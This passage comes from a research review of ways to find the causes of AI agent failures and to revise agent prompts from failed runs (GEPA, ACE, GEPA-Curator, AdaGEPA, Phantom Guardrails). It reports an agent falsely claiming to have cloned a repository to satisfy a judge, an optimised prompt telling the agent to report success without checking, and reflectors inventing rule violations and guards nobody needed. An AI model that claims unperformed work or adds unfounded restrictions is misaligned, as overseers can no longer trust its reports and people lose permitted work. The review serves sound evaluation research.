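Of the main judges' 162 labels, 107 marked a step where V did not drop. Only 7 marked the decisive step, while 67 came before it and 43 came after the point of no return. The two GPT-6 judges tended to mark an early step that looked wrong but did not lower V, while GPT-5.5 and o3 more often marked a late step.

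The number 107 is imprecise, because with 16 continuations on each side, chance can easily hide a drop of 0.1 in V. But V fell by 0.2 or more at only 9 of the 162 labels, so few of the labels can mark a step that was mainly responsible for the failure.

The count of 7 is weaker evidence because the decisive step is hard to measure. Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves where they knew the largest drop, and it found the exact step only 28% of the time. In an erosion, several steps may have similar drops, and telling them apart would take many more continuations. The point of no return is more stable, and it doesn't require choosing between similar drops.

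The instructions counted only errors that contributed to a wrong outcome, so flagging a successful run was a false failure. Under a broader definition of error, such a flag could be correct, because agents recover from many errors. The human and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never flagged successful runs, yet they were hardly better at finding the drop. Good results on successful runs therefore don't show that a labeler can find causes.

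### Does it help to start over?

Shen and colleagues also asked when an agent should give up and start the task again with its remaining steps. Their *restart point* is the first step where the expected success rate of a fresh start is at least 0.10 higher than that of continuing. They calculated these rates from the measured curves and the original eight runs of each task.

| When the agent starts over | Success on failed runs | Success on all runs of these tasks |
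|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the measured point raises expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labeled lowers it. This comparison is rather unfair to the judges because it assumes that an agent using the measured values never abandons a run that would have succeeded, while one using a judge's labels abandons successful runs as often as the judge flagged them. On failed runs alone, restarting at the steps labeled by the GPT-6 judges did slightly better than restarting at the measured point.

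Always restarting at step 10 did best on failed runs because it gave all 47 of them a second attempt, while only 30 had a measured restart point. The restart results therefore depend mostly on how many failed runs are restarted early enough and whether good runs are left alone. They are weaker evidence than the measured drops about who can find the cause of a failure.

Shen and colleagues then actually restarted the 30 runs that had a restart point, making eight fresh attempts for each. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and with 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where starting over and continuing are the same thing. As expected, their published results for each run show almost no difference in these 13, with success rates of 26% for fresh attempts and 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, fresh attempts succeeded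 49% of the time, compared with 25% for continuing. Giving up on a bad run therefore has a real benefit, but an agent can't run hundreds of continuations to measure it while a user waits. It would need a way to estimate V with much less computation.

### A weaker agent

The second agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that solved the task in 34% of its runs. Shen and colleagues measured 60 of its failures with 20,720 continuations. V did not drop at 63% of the labels they tested, and the judges named the decisive step in only 14 of their 240 answers. The GPT-6 judges flagged all ten successful runs.

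The second agent gained only 0.05 from the measured restart point, since starting over helps an agent less if it usually fails. Its curves are also harder to interpret because each continuation had only the steps left from the original 100. Of these continuations, 58% ran out of steps, compared with 31% for the main agent. V can then fall because few steps remain, even if the agent is doing nothing wrong. Shen and colleagues had set a limit of 35% on the share that run out, so they use the second agent to check the label results but not the restart gains.

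### Failures that prefix values can't explain

Only 21 of the 150 tasks were informative for the main agent. It solved 93 of the others at least seven times out of eight, and 36 at most once. Those 36 matter a lot to a developer, because a failure that happens nearly every time is an obvious candidate for a new instruction. But if the train agent always read 05/06 as 6 May, V would be zero from the start and no step would show a drop. A judge could still find the mistake by reading the trace, and one line about date formats might fix it.

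For the same reason, a label on a step where V doesn't drop may still be useful. The change in V measures a step against what this agent would usually do next, whereas the judges were told to assess whether the step was wrong given the evidence at the time. A bad step that the agent was almost certain to take therefore lowers V only slightly.

Replay also requires an environment that behaves the same way twice. In about a quarter of the runs it did not, even in containers without internet access, mostly because a command printed something random. A live booking system is much harder to restore to an earlier state, since seats sell out.

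In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should back claims about causes with restarts and measure how faithful those restarts are. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. Shen and colleagues compared each replay with the original run, which is a better check because comparing copies only with each other would have missed this problem.

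### AgentRx: checking constraints along the trace

Restarts take hundreds of continuations per failure, so few teams will use them routinely. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes much less compute because it never reruns the agent. It gives a judge a list of specific things that went wrong, with evidence, before asking where the run failed.

A language model first writes constraints from the tool definitions and any written policy. As it goes through the trace, it adds constraints based on what has happened so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. For example, when a shopping agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirts, the test recounts the T-shirts in the tool's result. Code can check this constraint, while a language model checks vaguer ones. AgentRx logs each violation with its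 evidence. The judge reads the log alongside the full trace and picks the first error the agent did not recover from. It can ignore violations that seem irrelevant.

Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs with human labels. The table shows how often GPT-5 chose exactly the same step as the annotators, with and without the method's additions.

| Source of the runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best AgentRx version |
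|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail support) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed set from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The improvement is clear for retail support, where the constraints can be based on a policy document. On Flash, the best version used only a checklist of failure types and no violations. Picking the best version for each source also makes the method look slightly better than it is. A cheaper version, which writes all the constraints at once, costs about $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

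A list of violations can also lead the judge to mistake a symptom for the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the agent planned the rest of its work as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. The judge attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. The block was easy to see, but the run had already gone wrong.

### SOAP: learning from failed runs without step labels

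*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that needs a collection of failed runs but no judge and no labels marking the faulty steps.

SOAP runs each step through an open model such as Qwen3.5-9B and averages the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally, into one vector per step. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the main directions in a large collection of these vectors mostly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a group of these directions and gives a step a high error score *S* if its vector aligns poorly with them.

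The highest score may still belong to a symptom, because every step after a mistake builds on it. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention, which shows roughly how much each later step draws on each earlier one. It passes part of the later steps' scores back:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

$B_i$ is the attention-weighted average score of the later steps that draw on step *i*, and γ sets how much that average counts. In one run, the original score was highest at the last step, where the agent only repeated its wrong answer. The correction moved the top score back four steps, to where the agent had misread a program's structure.

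With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP matched the human label in 47.6% of one set of short runs from the Who&When benchmark, and the best competing method matched it in 39.7%. These runs have at most ten steps, so a random guess would be right more than 10% of the time. On a set of much longer runs, the figures were 34.5% and 21.8%. Passing scores back raised SOAP's match rate from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but by only about one percentage point on the long ones. SOAP takes less than a second per trace on a powerful graphics processor.

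Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did use runs with labeled steps to choose the directions, the model layers and γ, so a team without any step labels would have to borrow these settings. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that raw hidden states separate faulty steps from other steps only to a limited extent, and trained an additional model to improve these states. That is compatible with SOAP's results, which depended on choosing the right directions. Using all 20 leading directions gave only 12.2% on the short runs.

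SOAP always picks the step with the highest score, so it will pick a step as the cause of failure even in a run that needed no repair. If half of the runs in a set were wrongly labeled as failures, half of SOAP's picks will come from such runs.

### What do the scores mean?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the Who&When labels. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts labeled these errors by reading the logs, without correcting any steps and rerunning the agent to check. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers, and discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. SOAP agreed with these experts 47.6% of the time on short runs, but that figure doesn't show how often fixing the step it chose would have made the run succeed.

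AgentRx has the same problem, although its annotators agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs. People who read the same trace under the same guidelines can make the same mistake. Different guidelines can produce different answers. Barke and colleagues relabeled some Who&When runs and found one where the agent had recovered from the marked error by switching tools, then failed later because it invented a file path. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnosing with Insights* that Who&When typically marks the first possible mistake, which a capable agent may later repair.

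Shen and colleagues' results don't show how many of these labels are wrong, because their tasks, agents and instructions were different and they had only one human annotator. They do show that the method that agrees best with labels may not be the best at locating the drop in V. Among the ways of choosing a step, the small model GPT-6 Luna ranked first by agreement with other judges' labels, but fourth by how much of the drop lay within one step of the choice. The two rankings were still moderately correlated. The GPT-6 judges did best on the second measure but captured only 16% of the drop, compared with 4% for a random step.

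Labels based on judgment can still help choose among runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on their labels and used it to pick the best of several runs at the same task, which raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%. But recognising a bad run is easier than finding the step that ruined it, so this gain is only weak evidence that the labels identify the causes of failures.

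A developer who needs to know the cause can use a method that takes little compute to suggest a step, then test only that step. *DoVer* (2025) edits the agent's messages at the suspected step and reruns the agent from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that has the agent redo a suspected step and measures how the outcomes change, though the tests of its accuracy used only synthetic cases. Both methods still need a way to restart a run partway through.

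In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) get around this by building new tasks. They keep the condition that supposedly triggered the error, change the rest, and check whether the agent makes the same mistake again. For the train agent, the new tasks might involve booking a hotel or a dentist's appointment, each with a date written like 05/06/2026. If they run at least three such tasks and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, they attribute it to the agent's general behaviour. This method can confirm mistakes that the agent makes every time, which prefix values can't locate. A language model still decides whether the new error matches the old one, so it would be sensible to have people check a sample of its decisions.

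## Revising prompts from failures: GEPA, ACE and GEPA-Curator

A reflector can turn failed runs into new instructions. GEPA, the closest competitor to STRACE on two of the benchmarks above, rewrites a prompt and tests each new version. ACE adds short lessons to a growing list. Both methods work best when better instructions could have prevented the failures. But runs also fail because a website is broken, a task is vague or a judge is unreliable, and GEPA-Curator tries to filter out such failures before they reach the reflector.

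### How GEPA revises a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that keeps a pool of prompts and improves them by trial and error. The developer supplies tasks, a way to score runs and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA splits the tasks into a feedback set, which the reflector learns from, and a validation set, which only provides scores. It scores the original prompt on the validation set and then repeats these steps:

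1. Pick a prompt from the pool as the parent.
2. Run the agent with that prompt on a small batch of feedback tasks, often just three.
3. Give the reflector the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. The reflector works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the agent on the same batch with the revised prompt, and discard the revision unless the average score went up.
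5. Score the surviving revision on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

If GEPA always picked the prompt with the best average as the parent, it could spend all its runs on small changes to one idea. It therefore considers every prompt that is the best, or joint best, on at least one validation task. Suppose the pool contains three prompts:

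| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Prompt B | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Prompt C | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Prompt A passes every task that C passes, so GEPA rules out C as a parent. A is among the best on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has a lower average, but something in it helps with task 4, and a later revision can build on that.

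Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA raised the average held-out score from 45.2% to 54.9%. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, reached 48.9% and used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA averaged about 3,900. GRPO did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) attributes many of the largest gains from such prompt methods to shortcuts in the scoring, so these figures may overstate GEPA's benefit.

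GEPA uses most of its runs for validation and never passes those runs to the reflector. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) saves runs by building a pool of 100 prompts using only the small-batch test, then fully validating 20 of them.

### ACE: a list of lessons

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that repeated rewriting destroys detail. It gives an example from an earlier method in which a model rewrote the agent's entire memory after every task. When the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

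ACE keeps a *playbook*, a list of separate lessons, and updates it without ever rewriting the whole text. Each lesson has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. For the train agent, one lesson might be that this calendar puts the day before the month, with six helpful uses and no harmful ones. ACE divides the work into three roles, which the same model can fill. The generator attempts a task and notes which lessons were useful, the reflector draws new lessons from the trace, and the curator decides what to add. Ordinary code then merges the additions into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

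On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as payments and music, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. ACE still scored 57.2% when the reflector had no access to correct answers, because it could learn from the errors the code produced. FiNER, a task in which a model labels figures in financial reports, produces no such errors. There, ACE without correct answers gained 0.4 points when it learned from a training set and lost 3.4 points when it learned during the test.

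Zhang and colleagues also told the reflector to write harmful lessons at regular intervals. FiNER accuracy was 76.1% with one harmful step in five and 78.3% with none. It fell below the original model's 70.7% only when every step was harmful. ACE can therefore tolerate occasional bad lessons when the other steps use correct answers, as they did in this test. A judge that repeats the same mistake would keep producing the same bad lesson, with nothing to correct it. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) tested more ordinary kinds of noise, which lowered ACE's score from 74.5% to between 69.3% and 73.1%.

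Unlike GEPA, ACE doesn't test a new lesson on validation tasks before keeping it. It relies on the counts and later pruning, but according to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), the released code only adds entries and doesn't prune them effectively. A bad lesson can therefore stay in the playbook for a long time.

### How two failures became a harmful instruction

GEPA tests its edits, but harmful ones still pass. *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows one of them from the trace to its effects. The agent was using a test copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store and share code.

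In one task, the agent had to view an example file called split_silence.py but wasn't told which project contained it. The agent searched the whole site and found nothing useful, and the judge suggested browsing projects and groups by hand. In another task, the agent had to expand a subgroup but looked only at public groups that had no subgroups. The judge suggested checking the agent's own groups.

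The reflector combined the two comments into one instruction for all tasks: if a search finds nothing, the agent should browse groups, projects and folders, checking its own before the public ones.

That is a sensible response to both failures, but it made the agent fail a task it could already do, which was to find a guide to web accessibility standards. With the old prompt, the agent recognised the right project on its starting page and opened the guide in five actions. With the new prompt, it first went through its own projects, the public listings and the help pages. It eventually returned to the right project, but ran out of its 30 actions before reaching the guide. The batch score still rose from 8 to 9, so GEPA accepted the edit.

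### Mixing learnable tasks with bad ones

To see how much such tasks matter, Yu and colleagues used earlier runs to sort GitLab tasks into four groups:

| Group | Results in earlier runs |
|---|---|
| Easy | Consistent success with the original prompt |
| Learnable | Frequent failure at first, but consistent success after at least one GEPA optimisation |
| Impossible | The lowest success rates with any prompt |
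| Flaky | About 50% success before and after optimisation, often because the judge gave different verdicts on similar results |

They then ran GEPA on the learnable tasks mixed with one other group at a time. With easy tasks added, the agent eventually solved nearly all 16 learnable tasks. With impossible or flaky tasks added, it peaked at 12.

This experiment is small, and the scores come from the same tasks that GEPA learned from. The bad tasks may also have done some of their damage without causing harmful edits. When the other tasks are easy, the reflector can fix almost every failure it reads from them. Impossible tasks fill the batch with failures it can't fix, which would slow learning even if every edit were harmless. The accessibility guide is better evidence that some edits do harm.

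With the flaky mixture, the agent also learned to satisfy the judge without doing the work. At one point the reflector told the agent to perform some plausible action when a task didn't specify its target. In a later run, the agent had to clone a code repository (copy it to a computer). It only looked up the command, then claimed to have cloned the repository. The judge accepted this because the agent had no terminal in which to run the command. This missed failure made the prompt look better than it was.

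### Why validation doesn't filter out the bad edits

GEPA accepts or rejects edits by their average scores, so an edit that fixes two tasks and breaks one will pass. An edit that has no effect can also pass by luck. Suppose the batch contains two flaky tasks that each succeed half the time, and the other results stay the same. There is a 31% chance that the flaky tasks do better after the edit than before it. With four flaky tasks, the chance is 36%.

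Scores on small batches are unreliable even when the grading is accurate. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 458 prompt edits that had improved the score on a batch of three tasks. On the full validation set, only 233 beat their parent prompt, while 171 did worse and 54 scored the same. The tasks were mathematics problems and instructions whose results code can check, so an unreliable judge can't explain the mismatch.

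A larger validation set reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. If, during learning, the judge accepts a false claim to have cloned a repository, it will probably accept the same claim during validation. Validation also can't improve the reflector's edits. Even a perfect test could only reject the bad ones after GEPA had used runs to produce and test them.

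### Skipping noisy tasks and showing past successes

GEPA-Curator adds another language model, the curator, which keeps a history of every training task. Before each batch, the curator reads a task's past traces and verdicts and decides whether to run the task again. It can skip a task that the agent has clearly mastered, one that the available tools can't complete, or one where similar behaviour keeps getting different verdicts. In unclear cases, it runs the task.

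The curator skips tasks only temporarily, because with a later prompt the agent may solve a task that seemed impossible or fail one that it had mastered. Tasks classified as impossible waited an average of 5.5 passes through the training set before their next run in the first third of training and 8.8 passes in the last third, while flaky tasks had shorter waits.

The curator can also choose one past success on the same task for the reflector to compare with the new run if it fails. For the accessibility guide, comparing the five-action success with the 30-action failure would give the reflector a good chance of identifying the new search instruction as the cause of the detour. The curator needs at least one other clean success to support its choice, so that it doesn't use a run that was marked successful by luck as the example.

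Other methods make similar comparisons. *RefCon* (2026) prompts a model to find the decisions that separate successes from failures, and *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) prompts one to find the earliest point where the runs diverged. The restart experiment above is a reason for some caution, since an early difference may not have affected the outcome. Unlike Microsoft's Skill Optimization, GEPA-Curator can compare runs of the same task, because it runs its training tasks repeatedly.

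In the last third of training on four websites, the curator supplied a past success for about half of the failures. For 31%, the agent had never succeeded at the task, and for the remaining 19%, the curator rejected all the recorded successes as unreliable.

The curator marked 75 of the 1,581 website tasks (4.7%) as impossible or flaky at some point. That is far fewer than in the mixing experiment, but a random batch of 16 tasks would still have about a 54% chance of containing at least one. These tasks also fail more often than others, so they make up more than 4.7% of the failures the reflector reads.

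Yu and colleagues checked the curator's decisions with a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. When the history showed inconsistent verdicts, Claude Opus 5 correctly skipped the task in 61 of 64 cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 57 of 68. These figures measure agreement with Astra, which could misread the same traces.

### Results on held-out tasks

The agent in the main tests was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Where a table cell below has two success rates, the first is with Gemini 3.1 Pro reflecting and curating, and the second is with Claude Opus 5.

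| Held-out tasks | Original prompt | GEPA | ACE | GEPA-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four websites, average | 72.4% / 73.1% | 78.7% / 79.5% | not tested | 82.1% / 84.5% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 66.9% | 82.4% / 95.8% | 90.1% / 89.7% | 91.8% / 98.4% |
| AppWorld, normal | 8.9% | 38.0% / 52.9% | 55.7% / 61.2% | 58.7% / 68.8% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 5.6% | 27.8% / 32.5% | 34.5% / 33.4% | 46.2% / 46.4% |
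| τ-bench (retail support) | 52.0% | 75.4% / 82.9% | 80.6% / 61.7% | 84.0% / 82.9% |

Counting each website separately, GEPA-Curator beat GEPA in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other. It beat ACE in all eight.

Yu and colleagues give a spread for each score, usually one to four points. They tested each finished prompt five times, apparently after a single optimisation per setting, so the spread shows how much the score varies with the same prompt. It doesn't show how much the prompt itself would change if the optimisation were repeated, and that variation may be large. ACE scored 80.6% on τ-bench with Gemini but only 61.7% with Opus, and a single optimisation can't show whether ACE works poorly with Opus or just happened to produce a bad playbook.

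A gain of two or three points on one website is therefore weak evidence. The consistency of the gains across benchmarks and the 14 to 21 point gains over GEPA on AppWorld are more convincing. However, the original AppWorld prompt was very poor, which left plenty of room for basic corrections. The gains over GEPA on AppWorld were smaller, at 8 and 11 points, when a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, served as agent, reflector and curator.

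Another weakness of the website results is that a judge also graded the held-out tasks, so a prompt optimized to satisfy the judge would do well on them too. The finished GitLab prompt had a success rate of 85% on held-out tasks, but it contains some doubtful advice of this kind. It instructs the agent to treat a "Not Found" page after creating a project as success and to finish without checking. The prompt attributes the page to a bug in the test site, but on a working site this instruction could make the agent report projects that don't exist. The two parts of the prompt also contradict each other about which command ends a task.

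### Which parts of the method help?

Yu and colleagues also tested the two halves of the curator's job separately and replaced its judgment with simple rules. The numerical rule skips a task for one pass after three successes in a row and for three passes after three failures in a row. The rule for past successes always shows the latest one.

| Version | GitLab | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge |
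|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 82.8% | 38.0% | 27.8% |
| Curator chooses tasks only | 84.2% | 46.9% | 27.7% |
| Curator chooses successes only | 84.7% | 46.8% | 35.9% |
| Full GEPA-Curator | 88.6% | 58.7% | 46.2% |
| Numerical rule for tasks | 81.8% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| Latest success | 84.1% | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| Both simple rules | 85.1% | 52.0% | 36.4% |

On AppWorld, which checks outcomes with code, the numerical rule did at least as well as the curator's choice of tasks. On GitLab, where a judge decides whether the agent succeeded, the rule did slightly worse than plain GEPA. A plausible explanation is that a flaky task produces a mixture of successes and failures, just like a difficult task that the agent is starting to learn, and counting results can't distinguish the two. The curator can read the traces and see that the agent did the same thing each time. But the difference on GitLab is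 only 2.4 points, or about five of the 200 tasks, and these scores come from the validation set that was also used to select the final prompt. The rule's weakness with a flaky judge is therefore much less certain than its success on AppWorld.

The largest gains came on AppWorld, where the grading is clean, so avoiding wrong labels can't be the main reason GEPA-Curator works. Past successes and better use of the available runs probably matter more.

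Hiding doubtful failures from the reflector can make results worse. In another AppWorld test, the agent ran every task in the batch, and a model then removed the failures it classified as ones a new prompt couldn't fix. This method scored 31.4% on the normal tasks and 16.4% on the challenge tasks, below plain GEPA on both. Yu and colleagues suggest that the method wasted runs, but plain GEPA had the same number of runs and no filter. The filter probably removed failures that the reflector could have used to improve the prompt.

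### The comparison at equal cost

Reading task histories costs money, and even a cheaper version of GEPA-Curator that keeps shorter histories cost 1.31 times as much as GEPA. Yu and colleagues also tried stopping this version before its total cost exceeded GEPA's.

| Held-out tasks | GEPA | GEPA-Curator at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| Shopping | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Shopping Admin | 71.5% | 70.7% |
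| Reddit | 77.6% | 85.8% |
| ALFWorld | 82.4% | 94.3% |
| AppWorld, normal | 38.0% | 65.5% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 27.8% | 51.8% |
| τ-bench | 75.4% | 77.7% |

Performance fell only on Shopping Admin, the site for managing an online shop. The drop was about one of the 150 held-out tasks, so it is best treated as a tie. The average gain was 10.1 points, but almost two thirds of it came from the two AppWorld tests, which share one optimised prompt. Without them, the average gain is 4.8 points, which is still good for no extra cost.

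ACE cost $769 on ALFWorld, AppWorld and τ-bench combined, compared with $174 for the cheaper full run of GEPA-Curator.

### AdaGEPA: choosing failures by weakness

GEPA-Curator checks whether a task's results are informative, whereas AdaGEPA picks tasks that match the current prompt's weaknesses. For example, if a booking assistant using the current prompt usually recognises what the user wants but gets the details wrong, AdaGEPA picks an example that tests details. It uses scores that GEPA has already recorded, so this needs no extra model calls.

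AdaGEPA replaces at most one of the three examples in a batch. Chen and colleagues had first tried choosing the whole batch to target large errors, repeated failures and neglected types of task. This method found better prompts early on, but the advantage didn't last. They suggest that revising a prompt to fix a few selected errors can damage behaviour that was already correct, and that keeping two ordinary examples limits that risk.

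The AdaGEPA experiments repeated the whole optimisation, unlike those of Yu and colleagues. On a set of dialogues with digital assistants, AdaGEPA's final validation score was 2.5 points higher than GEPA's across the first five pairs of optimisations. In a later study with ten pairs, the final scores were equal, though AdaGEPA led by 1.6 points halfway through. Its main benefit on this benchmark therefore seems to be speed. The 2.5-point gain that disappeared was about as large as GEPA-Curator's gain on GitLab with Gemini in the main tests, which came from a single optimisation.

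AdaGEPA assumes the recorded scores are correct, which is reasonable when code can check the answers. With an unreliable judge, it could make matters worse. If the judge in the retail example marked every correct fee waiver as a failure, AdaGEPA would treat waivers as a weakness and show the reflector more of them.

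## Recorded failures that were not the agent's mistakes

Developers use a language model, called a reflector, to explain why a run failed, and it can nearly always produce a reason. That is a problem if the agent did nothing wrong. The grader may have rejected a correct answer, the reflector may have reported a failure in a sound run, or the agent may have made the best choice and been unlucky. GEPA-Curator tries to skip tasks that look impossible or flaky, but a simpler loop learns from every failure it receives.

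### Broken tests and the Toolathlon audit

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ReasoningBank, a method in which a model writes short lessons after each run and the agent sees the most relevant ones in later tasks. One WebArena task was to find how much a customer had spent at One Stop Market on 19 April 2023. The agent checked all 37 orders, found none from that date and answered $0.00. The grader required the answer "0" and treated "0.00" as a different word, so it marked the run as failed.

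The model then wrote a lesson advising the agent to check other accounts, email addresses and guest purchases when an order is missing. On a task like this one, that advice would only waste steps. Ye and colleagues had chosen the benchmark's own verdicts because they found a judge's verdicts too noisy, but the benchmark's verdicts also contained false failures.

A Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, Yusen Hu's *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), suggests that such problems can affect many tasks. Hu studied agents that meet each task only once, as they often do in real work. ACE works fairly well on AppWorld, but Hu tried it on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark whose tasks involve 32 applications, such as email, calendars and databases. There, agents with ACE's lessons did not consistently do better than an agent without them.

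The experiment couldn't show why, so Hu built an automated workflow to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed, using the benchmark's internal files and the agents' traces. All 74 reports described a problem with the benchmark, and 35 also described an agent problem that the evidence supported. For the other 39 tasks, the audit gave no good reason to change the agent. For the 35 with both, a reflector given only the failing score can't determine which problem to fix.

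These figures don't mean that every Toolathlon task is broken. Hu chose tasks with many failures, and broken tests cause failures, so the sample was bound to contain a larger share of broken tests than the whole benchmark. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks have broken tests, and agents often fail 90 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 sound tasks. Then 90 of the 135 frequently failed tasks, or 67%, have broken tests, compared with 10% of all tasks. Hu gives the same warning about the 74 tasks.

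An agent can also fail a defective task for reasons unrelated to the defect. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes another automated audit, grades defects from critical (the task is impossible) to low (only an unusual case goes wrong). Counting every task with any defect puts a slightly vague instruction in the same group as an impossible task.

The result of 74 out of 74 could also mean that the workflow would find a problem in any task it examined. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang asked models to decide whether a coding agent or the task itself was responsible for each failure. Their best system could run code and tests, and agreed with humans almost as well as humans agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.93). Weaker models blamed the task too often and wrote plausible defences of the agent. Auditing some tasks that agents usually pass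 would help to show whether the thesis's workflow also blames the task too often.

The audit also leaves open whether broken tests made the lessons useless. AppWorld's tasks resemble each other and use the same apps, so a lesson from one often applies to the next. Toolathlon's tasks are more varied, so the lessons might have helped little even with perfect grading. Repeating the experiment with repaired tests would help separate these explanations.

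Showing the grader's criteria to the model that writes the lessons is a partial remedy. In the One Stop Market run, the criteria could have shown it that only the exact text "0" was missing. Ye and colleagues provided the criteria along with error messages from the website and a clearer description of what the agent could do. With the tasks in a shuffled order, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, which was still below the 54.8% the agent scored with no lessons.

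### A failure that never happened: Phantom Guardrails

A reflector can also report a failure when every record shows that the run was fine. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Guardrails* with a simple board game on a four-by-four grid. They showed a reflector 12 recorded games of four moves each, with every move marked as legal or illegal. The reflector could switch on any of four guards (code that checks or changes what passes between the agent and the game) or leave them all off.

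One guard was described only as blocking a "special-rule violation". It targeted illegal castling, named after the chess move in which the king and a rook move together. The program that generated the games could produce only ordinary moves such as B2, so the researchers had to insert any castling violations by hand. Code checked the records for violations, so the results didn't depend on a judge.

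The instructions told the reflector that it was looking at "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. They also told it to leave out any guard that wasn't justified. In each condition, five models did the task 12 times each, for a total of 60 runs.

| Games shown to the reflector | Runs that switched on the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| All legal, with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
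| All legal, with some squares repeated by chance | 15 of 60 |
| Four real castling violations | 60 of 60 |

The models could therefore recognise a real violation and usually left the guards off when the games had no pattern. But they sometimes invented a rule when they saw a harmless repetition. In one reply, glm-5.1 pointed out that the agent had played B2 three times in one game and claimed that this broke a rule against playing a cell twice. The game has no such rule, and the record marked all three moves as legal.

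Of the 15 runs with invented violations, 11 were among glm-5.1's 12 runs, three were from Qwen3.7-max, and one was from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other two models invented none. The overall rate of 25% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical model would do. Wang and colleagues later tested three more models, and only one of them invented violations, in 2 of its 12 runs.

Further tests showed that three conditions had to coincide when the model made a single proposal:

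- The pattern had to resemble a familiar game rule. Repeated squares planted in exactly four games led to 13 inventions in 60 runs. Moves in a single column, along a diagonal or in the corners led to none in 180.
- The rules had to seem possibly incomplete. When a note stated that the legality marks covered every rule of the game, there were no inventions in 60 runs.
- The instructions had to presuppose failures. When they instead referred to "logged games" and asked which guards the games justified, there were again none in 60.

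Both wording changes take little effort, so developers have little reason not to make them. However, 12 of the 13 inventions with planted squares also came from glm-5.1, so the results from the three conditions mostly reflect one model. A true rate of up to about 6% could still produce a result of 0 in 60.

In an earlier version of the experiment, about computer security, models added defences in 59 of 60 runs that Wang and colleagues believed contained no attacks. A review found that some of the supposedly harmless text was attack instructions, so the defences were justified. After the researchers corrected this and other faults, models added defences in 12 of 60 runs with security-related words and 9 of 60 with ordinary words, a difference that chance can easily explain.

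### Why the invented fix stays

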